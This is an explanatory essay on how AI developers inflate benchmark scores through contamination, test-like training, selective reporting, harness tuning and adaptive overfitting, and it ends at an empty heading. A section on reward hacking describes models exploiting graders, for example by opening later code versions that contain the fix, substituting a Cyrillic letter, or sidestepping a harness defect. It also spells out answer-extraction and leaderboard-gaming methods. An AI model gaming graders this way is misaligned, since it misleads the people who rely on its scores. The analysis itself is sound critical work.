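# How the people who build AI models game training and evaluation

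## What gaming by developers is and where it can enter

Companies that build AI models compare them by their scores on standard tests and publish the scores when they release a model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 20 such tests for four publicly available language models. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average, 85.17. When the researchers marked wrong every test item that a model had written out in full, including the answer, without being given it in the prompt, ERNIE's average fell to 68.55, the lowest of the four.

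Gaming by developers means choices by the people who build a model that raise a score more than they raise the ability it is meant to measure, whether or not they intend this. ERNIE's recitations are strong evidence that test items were in its training data, but they do not show how the items got there. A buyer who trusts the score is misled equally whether an engineer added the items or a web crawler collected them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark gaming" more narrowly, for strategic actions that improve a model's rank. The broader definition is more useful to outsiders, who can often measure an inflated score but can seldom establish a motive.

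The general worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reads the law as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. Practitioners use the term "benchmaxxing", which Heiner (2026) uses in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* to mean training toward benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about.

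### Benchmarks, rewards and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives a model bug reports from real Python software and counts the fixes that pass the software's tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a common definition which adds that people conceive of the tasks and the metric as representing some ability. Gaming exploits this interpretation. A model's score on SWE-bench Verified is the share of these particular bugs that it fixed, but readers take the score as a measure of programming ability.

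A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. Branford and Kraft note that a high place brings downloads, citations and trust. Rankings also help people who have no time to study how a test works. Heiner, whose company, Surge, sells training data and builds its own benchmarks, thinks this is why rankings with well-known weaknesses keep their influence.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe how reinforcement learning (RL) works. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful strategies more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests, another model with a list of criteria, or a person. The task, tools and grader together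 make up an RL environment. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

A benchmark has the same parts as a training environment, and a developer can use one environment to train a model or to test it. One employee of a supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

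The harness is the software around the model. It supplies prompts and tools, sets time limits and determines what happens when an attempt fails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness that runs a test from the harness (or scaffold) that lets a model act as an agent, using tools over many steps, and a published score depends on both.

### From training data to launch table

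Take an invented model, Heron, whose equally invented maker wants it to do well on DeskTest, a benchmark of 500 office tasks.

The maker first chooses the training data. Much of it comes from the web, where copies of DeskTest's tasks and answers circulate, and they will end up in Heron's training data unless somebody removes them. Heiner says the same of public benchmarks in general: contamination requires no decision, while avoiding it takes active effort. Suppose the maker's filter misses 25 of the 500 tasks, and Heron would have solved 15 of those 25 unaided. Memory turns the other ten into passes and adds two points to the score. (An auditor who marked all 25 wrong, as in the ERNIE test, would take off five points. That correction can overshoot, and it can also fall short, because a model may remember items that it never recites.)

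The maker next buys several thousand RL tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price between $200 and $2,000 per task. Somebody has to decide which office skills the tasks cover, and if that person picks tasks in DeskTest's format, built on the same few applications, Heron's training becomes practice for DeskTest.

Gaming can also enter through the reward, because a grader can reward only what it checks. The maker can have the training grader check the same things as DeskTest's grader, down to the date format, or favour the kind of answer that wins votes. Heiner shows a reply to "What time is it?" padded with bold type, emoji and bullet points. He says it succeeds on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which ranks models by users' votes, but that a human evaluator would reject it.

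During training, the maker saves copies of Heron, called checkpoints, and must pick one to release. Suppose it saves twenty and picks the one with the highest DeskTest score. Some of the difference between their scores is luck, so the chosen checkpoint was probably lucky, and its score will tend to overstate how well it does on new tasks.

Then somebody sets up the harness for the official run. Heron may get one attempt at each task or several. In the usual notation, as Anthropic explains it, pass@1 is the chance of success on the first try and pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries. If Heron solves a given task in half of its attempts, its chance of a pass rises from 50% with one try to 87.5% with three (1 − 0.5³), though the model is the same. Prompts, tools and time limits also affect the score. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites the researchers behind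 SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, who raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 percentage points.

The maker's two remaining choices concern the launch table. It has run Heron on thirty benchmarks and must choose twelve to show. It must also choose where to get the figures for rival models. Marie compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published within days of each other around the start of September 2026, and found that many rival scores came from competitors' announcements or public leaderboards. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, Anthropic's Opus 5 had 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, which tests work in business software, Anthropic reported 26.9% for the same model and Meta reported 50.3%. Marie suspects differences in benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring. He accepts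 quoting a published score if the source is clear and the protocol matches, but he objects to tables that compare a fresh run of the new model at its best settings with old or low-effort runs of its rivals.

### Five practices that people run together

Nobody in Heron's story had to lie, or even think of the work as cheating. Critics tend to use one word for all of these practices, but distinguishing them helps.

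Fabrication is publishing a figure that no test run produced. It is a serious charge, and loose wording can suggest it by accident. In an interview that Branford and Kraft quote, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". He was describing the use of different models for different benchmarks, which is selection among real results.

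Training on test items means including a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden grading tests in the training data, so that part of the score measures recall. The clearest sign is that the model exactly reproduces items that weren't in its prompt, as ERNIE did.

Training on the test task uses material that resembles the benchmark but doesn't contain its items. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish this from contamination. A filter that looks for copies of test questions will find little to remove. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues point out this gap in standard decontamination methods in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*. The model may gain a real skill, but one narrower than the score suggests. A weaker model with more of this training can also outrank a stronger one with less.

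Selective reporting changes the published record without changing the model. The developer tests several versions, settings or benchmarks and publishes only the best results, so each published figure is true. Disclosure largely fixes the problem, because if Heron's maker publishes all thirty results, readers can allow for the selection themselves. Disclosure doesn't do the same for fabrication.

Honest optimisation raises the score by making the model better at the work. Trying hard to raise a score is not evidence of gaming. Anthropic advises teams to build tests that their agents mostly fail, so that they have "a hill to climb". Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that this kind of climbing is easy and that the difficulty is knowing what to improve on.

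Researchers on school testing faced this problem much earlier. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) separated meaningful score gains from inflated ones and proposed sorting forms of test preparation by their likely effect on the validity of the gains. This approach also suits AI, since all developers prepare their models in some way and the useful question is what a reader can still conclude from the score.

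### Hard cases

Suppose a lab trains its model heavily on spreadsheets, both because customers want help with them and because a prominent benchmark tests them. The customer demand is real, as Barber and Denain found office work to be one of the main growth areas for RL environments. Since the lab has both motives, testing the model on customers' files it has never seen, with their merged cells and missing dates, is more useful than asking which motive came first. If the training added 15 points on both the benchmark and the files, it was honest optimisation. If it added 15 on the benchmark but 9 on the files, six points of the benchmark gain are inflation, even though the training still helped customers considerably. Gaming therefore comes in degrees and can occur even when the skill is worth teaching. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) reached a similar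 conclusion about schools, where matching tests to the curriculum is not enough to prevent inflated scores.

The answer also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A fifteen-point gain may accurately reflect progress on spreadsheets. But if that gain counts toward an average that readers take for general competence, the training inflates the average, because the lab did not give the same attention to untested skills.

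When a grader is faulty, gaming can make a score more accurate. Heiner describes an office task whose grader accepts a phone number in only one format, although the instructions don't specify one. He says Anthropic's Fable does the task correctly 80% of the time but scores 20%. If Anthropic trained Fable to use the accepted format, its score could rise to 80% with no gain in ability. This would meet the definition of gaming, and it would make comparisons misleading, because an equally able model that hadn't been trained on the format would still score 20%. Fixing the grader instead would correct both models' scores.

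Whether harness tuning is gaming depends on what customers get. If Heron's maker sells Heron with the harness it used for the test, the score reflects the product's performance, but if the harness exists only for the test, buyers will get worse performance than the score indicates.

### When a model's exploit becomes its developer's

Reward hacking is when a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, treats reward hacking and contamination as separate ways a model can solve a benchmark without being more useful in practice. In programming tasks, according to someone Barber and Denain interviewed, a model can look up a solution or open later versions of the software that already contain the fix. Heiner gives a simpler example, a story-writing task whose grader only counted capital I's. An answer that used a Cyrillic letter of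 the same shape got full marks.

In these cases the model finds the loophole, and the developer usually wants to close it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment.

Whether an inflated score counts as gaming can depend on what the developer knows. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed to have improved at querying databases. The model tended to limit how many rows a query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. The higher score was a measurement error as long as nobody knew about the defect. If the team had found the defect and still published the score without a note, it would have been gaming, because they would have chosen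 to let the error stand. A developer who knowingly leaves a loophole in a training task because the benchmark has the same one is also gaming.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

An outsider who sees only Heron's launch table cannot tell which of these choices affected the scores. Researchers can calculate, given some assumptions about luck, how much a score should rise when a developer picks the best of twenty checkpoints, but they cannot show this way that any company did so. The people who build the training tasks might have such evidence, because they know what their customers ordered and sometimes why. But few of them talk, and those who do are often anonymous and have products to sell.

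Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause. Researchers train copies of one model with and without test-like material and compare the scores. They can rarely afford to do this with models as large as those leading labs sell, so they have to infer whether the results hold for commercial models.

Audits of a leaderboard's records, or of a benchmark's tasks and graders, can establish that a fault or an undisclosed practice exists, but showing how much it changed the scores usually takes further argument. Case reports reconstruct a single release in detail, but they don't show how common such releases are, because it is the bad ones that attract attention. Comparisons across many models, typically of scores on an old public test against scores on a fresh one, do indicate the usual size of the distortion. They are weaker evidence of its cause, because lower scores on the new test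 may mean that models had learned the old questions, or only that the new ones are harder.

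## Theory: how selection and repeated testing inflate a score

A benchmark score depends partly on luck. Heron would have scored slightly differently on DeskTest with another 500 office tasks of the same difficulty, and a rating based on users' votes would have been different if other users had voted. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For a model that passes half of 500 tasks, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A developer who tests once and publishes the result is as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If the developer tests several versions and publishes the highest score, that score is more likely to be a lucky one.

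### Why the best of several scores is too high

If two models have exactly equal ability, their scores differ only by luck. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average is right in the long run, but adding half the distance pushes the result upward. If the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard error σ, half the distance averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Picking the higher score therefore overstates the models' ability by more than half a standard error on average, even though neither score was biased before the pick.

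With N models, the chance that every error stays below a given value is the chance for a single model raised to the power N, which gives the distribution of the highest error. The average highest error is σ times a factor that depends only on N. This factor is 0.85 for three models, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. If the standard error is 10 rating points, the highest-rated of ten identical models gets a rating about 15 points too high on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 20 points too high. The factor grows slowly because large errors are rare, and it never exceeds √(2 ln N).

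Whether 15 points matter depends on how close together the models' scores are. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model on LM Arena was winning only 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, that is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place. A model that gained 15 points by luck could therefore move up five places.

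The calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent, which overstates the gain when the versions come from one model. Heron's twenty checkpoints will tend to pass and fail the same DeskTest tasks, and luck that they all share doesn't increase the gain from picking the best one. With independent errors, picking the best of the twenty would add about 4.2 percentage points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves to 2.1. Selection also distorts rankings less than scores when every developer does it. A developer who tries 27 equally good versions gains 20 points on a rival who tries one, but fewer than five on a rival who tries ten.

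### Luck that fades and differences that last

Real variants are seldom identical, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to the standard error of each measured rating. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the highest will be about 22 points above the average. Half of that lead reflects a higher true rating, so when new users vote on the winner, its rating should settle about 11 points above the average of the ten. In general, the real share of the lead is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true ratings and σ is the standard error.

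Fresh data removes only the noise. Any difference that remains is in whatever the test rewards, which may not be ability. If one variant wins votes with bold type and emoji, like the padded reply that Heiner showed, the same kind of users will favor it again in new votes.

The AI company Cohere warns that letting some developers privately test more variants on Chatbot Arena before they publish the best one may inflate rankings. Hays and colleagues point out that luck from a private test cannot carry over if the platform leaves out those votes and collects new ones after release. Those developers would still have the advantage of choosing from more variants.

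A company that cares only about its best placing can still benefit from luck by publicly entering several copies of the same model. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, since each copy gets its own random draw of votes. If ten companies have equally good models and one enters ten copies, its chance of first place rises from 10% to 53% (10 in 19). An extra copy also changes the competition every other model faces, which can help or hurt the company, but this influence becomes small as votes accumulate. The researchers proved that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy raises the company's expected payoff whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. They then simulated votes, treating LM Arena's ratings of January 1, 2026 as the true ones. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy, and the gains were larger in categories with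 fewer votes per pair of models.

Their remedy makes each company commit to a ranking of its own models. The platform then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models ranked above it. If a company submits two identical copies, its best result is the score of the copy it ranked first, so it gains nothing from the second. But a company may have reasons to misreport its ranking. If it expects to win only among models with downloadable weights, it might rank its downloadable model above a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the downloadable model's score.

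### Extracting the answers from the scores

A developer can inflate a score much more by using each result to decide what to try next than by only picking among finished models. Fitting a test set this way is called adaptive overfitting, and it works even when nobody has seen the answers.

Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack on machine-learning competitions. In these competitions, entrants upload answers and the organiser reports a score but keeps the correct answers secret. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes/no items and the attacker may make 400 submissions before the final one.

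The attacker fills in 400 answer sheets by flipping coins. On average a sheet gets 5,000 items right, with a standard error of 50. The attacker keeps the sheets that score at least half, about 200 of them. These average about 5,040 correct answers, or 50.4%. For each item, the attacker then submits the answer that most of the kept sheets give. On a typical item, about 100.8 of the 200 sheets will be right, 0.8 more than an even split, and chance moves that number by about 7 in either direction. The majority is therefore right on roughly 54.5% of the items. On new items the same procedure would get 50%, because the attacker still knows nothing about the subject.

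Choosing the luckiest sheet would have gained much less. For a test of this length, the expected scores are as follows.

| Random submissions | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the kept sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% |

Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines this information. With k submissions and n items, the gain is about 0.225 × √(k/n) as long as it stays small, so four times as many submissions double it. Blum and Hardt proved that growth of this order occurs with probability at least two thirds if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. They also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score improved steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near chance. Rounding scores to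 five decimal places, as the competition platform Kaggle did, did not prevent the attack.

Choosing the models in advance makes a large difference. If a developer fixes 400 models before seeing any score, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that none of their scores on 10,000 items is off by more than 2.2 percentage points. This bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. The guarantee no longer holds once a score influences the next submission. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) identifies this as the flaw in the usual practice of testing on hidden data.

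A team that tries hundreds of changes to its training data, keeps those that raise a benchmark score and combines them is following a procedure similar to the one with coin flips, although no AI company submits actual coin flips. A search of the training data for test questions would find nothing. If the benchmark is public, the team can also score its model in-house as often as it likes, without anyone outside counting the attempts.

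Organisers could forbid such feedback by making developers specify every step beforehand, but developers would then learn nothing from a test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a method, Thresholdout, that keeps some feedback. It compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst gets only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ, the analyst gets the hidden result with random noise added. The guarantee holds however the analyst chooses the next question, and an analyst who seldom overfits can ask very many questions.

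These protections have drawbacks. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n to the Ladder's feedback, where n is the number of test items, mostly neutralised the majority attack. With 10,000 items, that standard deviation is three percentage points, enough to hide many of the differences that people consult leaderboards for. Thresholdout also needs training data from the same source as the hidden data, but benchmarks for language models typically come with only test items.

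Ordinary competitors seem to do far less harm than the attack shows is possible. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One possible reason, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who only check whether a new attempt is well above their previous best use little of the information in the scores. Tests with more than two possible answers are also harder to exploit. Feldman and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case bias shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answer options, until it reaches a floor of order k/n.

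However, the Kaggle result may not apply to AI companies. Entrants in those competitions had no reason to overfit the public test, because a separate test, used once, decided the final ranking. AI companies do have a reason, because they advertise the public score itself.

### Training on a benchmark as bribery

A developer who trains on the test items doesn't need to infer anything from scores. Gordienko and colleagues ask how much of a benchmark that combines many datasets such a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treat each dataset as a voter who ranks the models, and the leaderboard as the result of the election. Training on a dataset moves the developer's model to the top of that dataset's ranking without changing the order of its rivals. This has the same structure as shift bribery, a problem in election theory in which someone pays a voter a fixed price to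 move one candidate up.

Because of this equivalence, a result about elections also applies to leaderboards that use the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. On these leaderboards, finding the cheapest set of datasets that secures first place is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly and most computer scientists believe none exists.

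NP-hardness offers little protection because it concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and real benchmarks are small. With 24 datasets there are about 16.8 million possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for real leaderboards with standard optimisation software. A developer doesn't need the most efficient plan anyway and could train on everything.

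The number of datasets required is more informative and depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines results. Under the arithmetic mean, a developer should start with the datasets where its model has the most to gain. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of 24 tasks while the leader averages 75%. The model is 360 points behind in total and gains 40 points for each task it memorizes, so memorizing nine tasks closes the gap. Under mean win rate, the size of a gain on a task matters only through the number of rivals the model overtakes on that task. A model that beats half its rivals on every task reaches a mean win rate of about 94% after topping 21 tasks and about 96% after topping 22, so it must top 22 to pass a leader at 95%.

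Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number for every model on two leaderboards. The MMLU leaderboard has 22 models, tested on exam questions in 57 subjects. The BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard has 4,507 models, tested on 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of datasets the median model would have to train on. Pairwise majority means a model must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets.

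| Rule for combining results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Makers of models near the top are the most likely to be tempted to game the ranking, so those models matter more here than the median of the 4,507, for which mean win rate looks far safer. Under the arithmetic mean, 0.98% of models on BIG-Bench Hard could reach first place by training on at most five tasks. The share is 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Mean win rate therefore halves the number of close contenders compared with the arithmetic mean, but pairwise majority leaves even fewer.

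Another drawback is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list. Partly for this reason, HELM, the Stanford evaluation project that supplied the MMLU results, used mean scores for its 2025 leaderboard.

The calculation mostly overstates what a developer gains by training on a dataset. It assumes that the training produces a perfect score on that dataset and harms nothing elsewhere, whereas real training on leaked items may help only partly and make the model worse at other tasks. But it understates the gain by assuming that training on one dataset never improves the score on another, since practice on one reasoning task could well help with a similar one. The figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting how many datasets a real company would need.

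### The race between developers

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models why developers would spend money on test-specific training when rivals can do the same and cancel the gain. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The benchmark's designer first chooses how to run the test, and the developers then simultaneously decide how much effort to put into training for it.

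The theoretical model rests on several assumptions. Each AI model has a single underlying ability, which the developers know and the designer doesn't. Test-specific effort raises the score with diminishing returns, and each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. At equal effort, the abler AI model scores higher, and closing the gap with effort gets no easier at higher scores. Scores contain no noise. A developer's payoff is a reward that depends only on rank, minus the cost of the effort.

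Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They prove that in any equilibrium, nobody trains for the test and the models rank in order of ability. But an equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, overtaking would cost the lower-ranked developer at least as much as the higher place is worth.

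An example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose model A would score 80 and model B 79 without special training, first place is worth 10 units more than second, and B's maker can overtake A by spending 2. If neither trains for the test, B's maker will spend the 2 units. A's maker then does some training of its own and regains the lead, so B's maker has wasted its money and must either spend more or give up. If it gives up, A's maker no longer needs the extra training and drops it, and B's maker again has reason to overtake, so no combination of choices is stable.

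The argument explains why developers might keep training for a test even when none of them stays ahead for long. Chen and colleagues say it proves that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but their theorem shows less than that. It requires the reward for a higher place to exceed the cost of reaching it, and they didn't measure that reward for any company. The theorem also rules out only equilibria in which developers don't randomise their choices.

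The condition is easiest to meet when scores lie close together, as they do on old tests that all leading models nearly master and on new tests that they all mostly fail. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the top of the field is becoming more crowded, using data from LM Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. In their game-theoretic analysis, developers invest in different abilities to win more comparisons, and rivals can end up equally strong overall while keeping distinct strengths. The analysis leaves out gaming, because all investment in it produces real ability. But crowding makes gaming more tempting, since a small artificial gain moves a model past more rivals.

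Chen and colleagues propose that the designer remove developers' temptation to prepare for a test by training every model on the same test-specific data before scoring it. Further preparation then achieves little because of diminishing returns. They tried this "tune-before-test" idea on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used model size as a stand-in for ability. Without the common training, 18 extra training steps would have been enough to change the ranking, compared with at least 384,668 after 3,000 common steps.

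Both numbers come from curves fitted to the training results, and the larger one in particular should not be read as a measurement. The models also belonged to one family with a similar training history, while competing companies' models differ in much more than size. The designer would need to be able to train every entrant, and companies that keep their models' weights secret would have to allow this. A high score after the extra training may also reflect how well a model adapts to the test, which isn't quite what most users want to know.

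### How common is any of this?

The theory can't tell us how often this inflation happens. To apply the best-of-N formula to a company's published score, an outsider would need to know how many versions the company tested, how similar they were and whether the score came from fresh data.

Retesting helps, but a lower second score doesn't prove that the developer reported the best of several scores. The first-place model on a leaderboard is selected from many for its high score, so it was probably lucky, even if every developer tested only once.

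The formulas are more useful for ruling explanations out. With a standard error of 10 points, selection among equally good models could explain a drop of 15 or 20 points on fresh data. To produce an expected drop of 50 points, the developer would have had to choose among at least 268,000 versions, so an outsider should look for another cause, such as leaked items or a harder second test. Adaptive overfitting is also a possible cause, because the majority-vote attack gains about nine standard errors with only 400 submissions.

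## Testimony: how training tasks come to resemble benchmarks

Some people who order, build or sell training tasks have described the process to interviewers. Most of it is ordinary work, but the desire for good benchmark scores when a model launches can influence every step.

### Making a training task

A lab first decides which skills to train and who will build the tasks. Barber and Denain list as possible builders specialised startups, older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, the labs' own teams, and the companies whose software the model must learn to use. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 startups in this market. Almost all have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so they have good reason to build exactly what a customer asks for.

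Suppose Heron's maker orders 3,000 office software tasks from a supplier. It could describe its customers' work and let the supplier design the tasks. If it attaches a few DeskTest tasks as examples to save time, the supplier will probably copy DeskTest's format, with a short instruction, one file and one correct result. Real requests are often vaguer, and a good assistant may have to ask what the person wants.

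The supplier's engineers then build the software the model will practise in, often a copy of a real website or application. A simple website copy costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product like Slack. The engineers also choose the model's tools. If DeskTest lets models edit cells by typed command and the training software offers the same commands, Heron will get better at using them. That skill is less useful to a customer whose accounting program has only menus and buttons.

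Contractors who know the field write the tasks and expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. Suppose a DeskTest task asks for a monthly sales total, and the grader checks only the number in the cell. Heron can type in the number, which gives the right answer in 90% of attempts, or write a formula, which gives it in 80%. If the training grader also checks only the number, typing earns an average reward of 0.9 and a formula 0.8, so training favours typing. If the training grader instead gives 70% of the reward for the right number and 30% for using a formula, typing earns 0.63 and a formula 0.86. The formula is better for the customer because the total will update when somebody corrects a sales figure, but Heron will score ten points lower on DeskTest tasks of this kind than if it had learned to type the number.

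For programming, much of this work can be automated, because software projects already come with tests. Kourabi and Patel say the makers of SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub. They kept a change only if it made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5%. Kourabi and Patel expect that labs build training tasks in a similar way, though this is an inference. Such tasks look much like those in SWE-bench Verified. The likeness is partly deliberate, since *SETA* (2026), a paper on training environments, describes three public collections of training tasks as extensions of the original SWE-bench.

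The lab also filters tasks by difficulty. Common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success, and a batch of 128 has a 92% chance. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

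This filter can make training more like a benchmark even if nobody intends it. When a grader cannot recognise a good answer to a vague request, the pass rate is zero and the filter removes the task along with the impossible ones. The remaining tasks have answers that are easy to check, which benchmark designers also look for.

Finally, the lab decides how much training to devote to each kind of task. Suppose spreadsheets make up 60% of DeskTest, email 20% and calendars 20%, but 20%, 40% and 40% of customers' work. Suppose also that every 1,000 training tasks of one kind raise a model's score on that kind by ten points and don't affect its other scores. If Heron's maker divides its 3,000 tasks equally, Heron gains ten points on both DeskTest and customers' work. If it spends them all on spreadsheets, Heron gains 18 points on DeskTest and six on customers' work.

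Such decisions can affect models built after the launch that prompted them. Kourabi and Patel report that labs reuse copied websites for later models and feed records of earlier attempts back into training. A team could therefore inherit a bias toward DeskTest without looking at it.

### Sutskever's explanation

The best-known account of this process comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the rival lab Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to him that models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied. Sutskever agreed that this was confusing and described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, apologises, and then brings back the first.

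Sutskever had two possible explanations. One was that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The other was that developers inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals" when they choose training tasks. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, developers used all the data they could get and had little to choose. In reinforcement learning they must decide what to train on, and because they want good results at release, they ask which training would help with the tests.

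Dwarkesh Patel replied that he liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", who focus too much on evaluations. Many pages credit this line to Sutskever, including Teamday's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*, which quotes it in a summary of his views. The mistake makes an interviewer's quip look like an accusation by an insider. Sutskever had said only that he thought this happened and that it could explain a lot.

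Sutskever was also partly reporting hearsay. He introduced his remarks about other companies' training teams with "from what I hear", and he left OpenAI in 2024, before the market for training environments took off. His company is betting on new research ideas, so he has an interest in people believing that current methods fall short. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the conversation for "seat-of-the-pants speculation".

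Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming to explain why so much training might help so little elsewhere. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Dwarkesh Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first. The comparison doesn't show how much the long practice helped with other work, because anyone who does very well after 100 hours probably had unusual talent to begin with. Sutskever himself credited such students with an "it" factor.

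### Evaluation overfitting

Reinforcement learning researchers had described a similar problem long before. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues objected that many published results came from algorithms tuned on a very small set of environments. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson and colleagues named the wider problem "evaluation overfitting", in which an algorithm does well in a test but not in the range of conditions that the test represents.

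Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a program must learn to drive a weak car up a steep hill. A designer who already knows the best way to drive can build it into a program, and that program will beat every program that has to learn. Reinforcement learning was especially exposed to this because designers could usually run the test environment as often as they liked and adjust their algorithms to it.

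Whiteson and colleagues assumed a designer who cares only about the score, though they wrote that bias was typically unintentional. They reasoned that if a test holds up against a selfish designer, honest designers needn't worry about their own biases.

They also distinguished fitting, which means specialising in the intended conditions at the expense of others, from overfitting. By this standard, Heron's maker can train as heavily as it likes on the office work its customers do, but teaching Heron to type in totals because DeskTest doesn't check for formulas is overfitting.

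Whiteson and colleagues proposed drawing new environments for each test from a defined range. For example, a simulated helicopter might have to hover in an unknown wind. Designers can still overfit to the range if it doesn't match real conditions well, so they also proposed a version that keeps the range secret. That version needs a trusted third party, and they doubted that anyone could keep the secret long enough to compare algorithms over many years.

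### Do labs train toward benchmarks?

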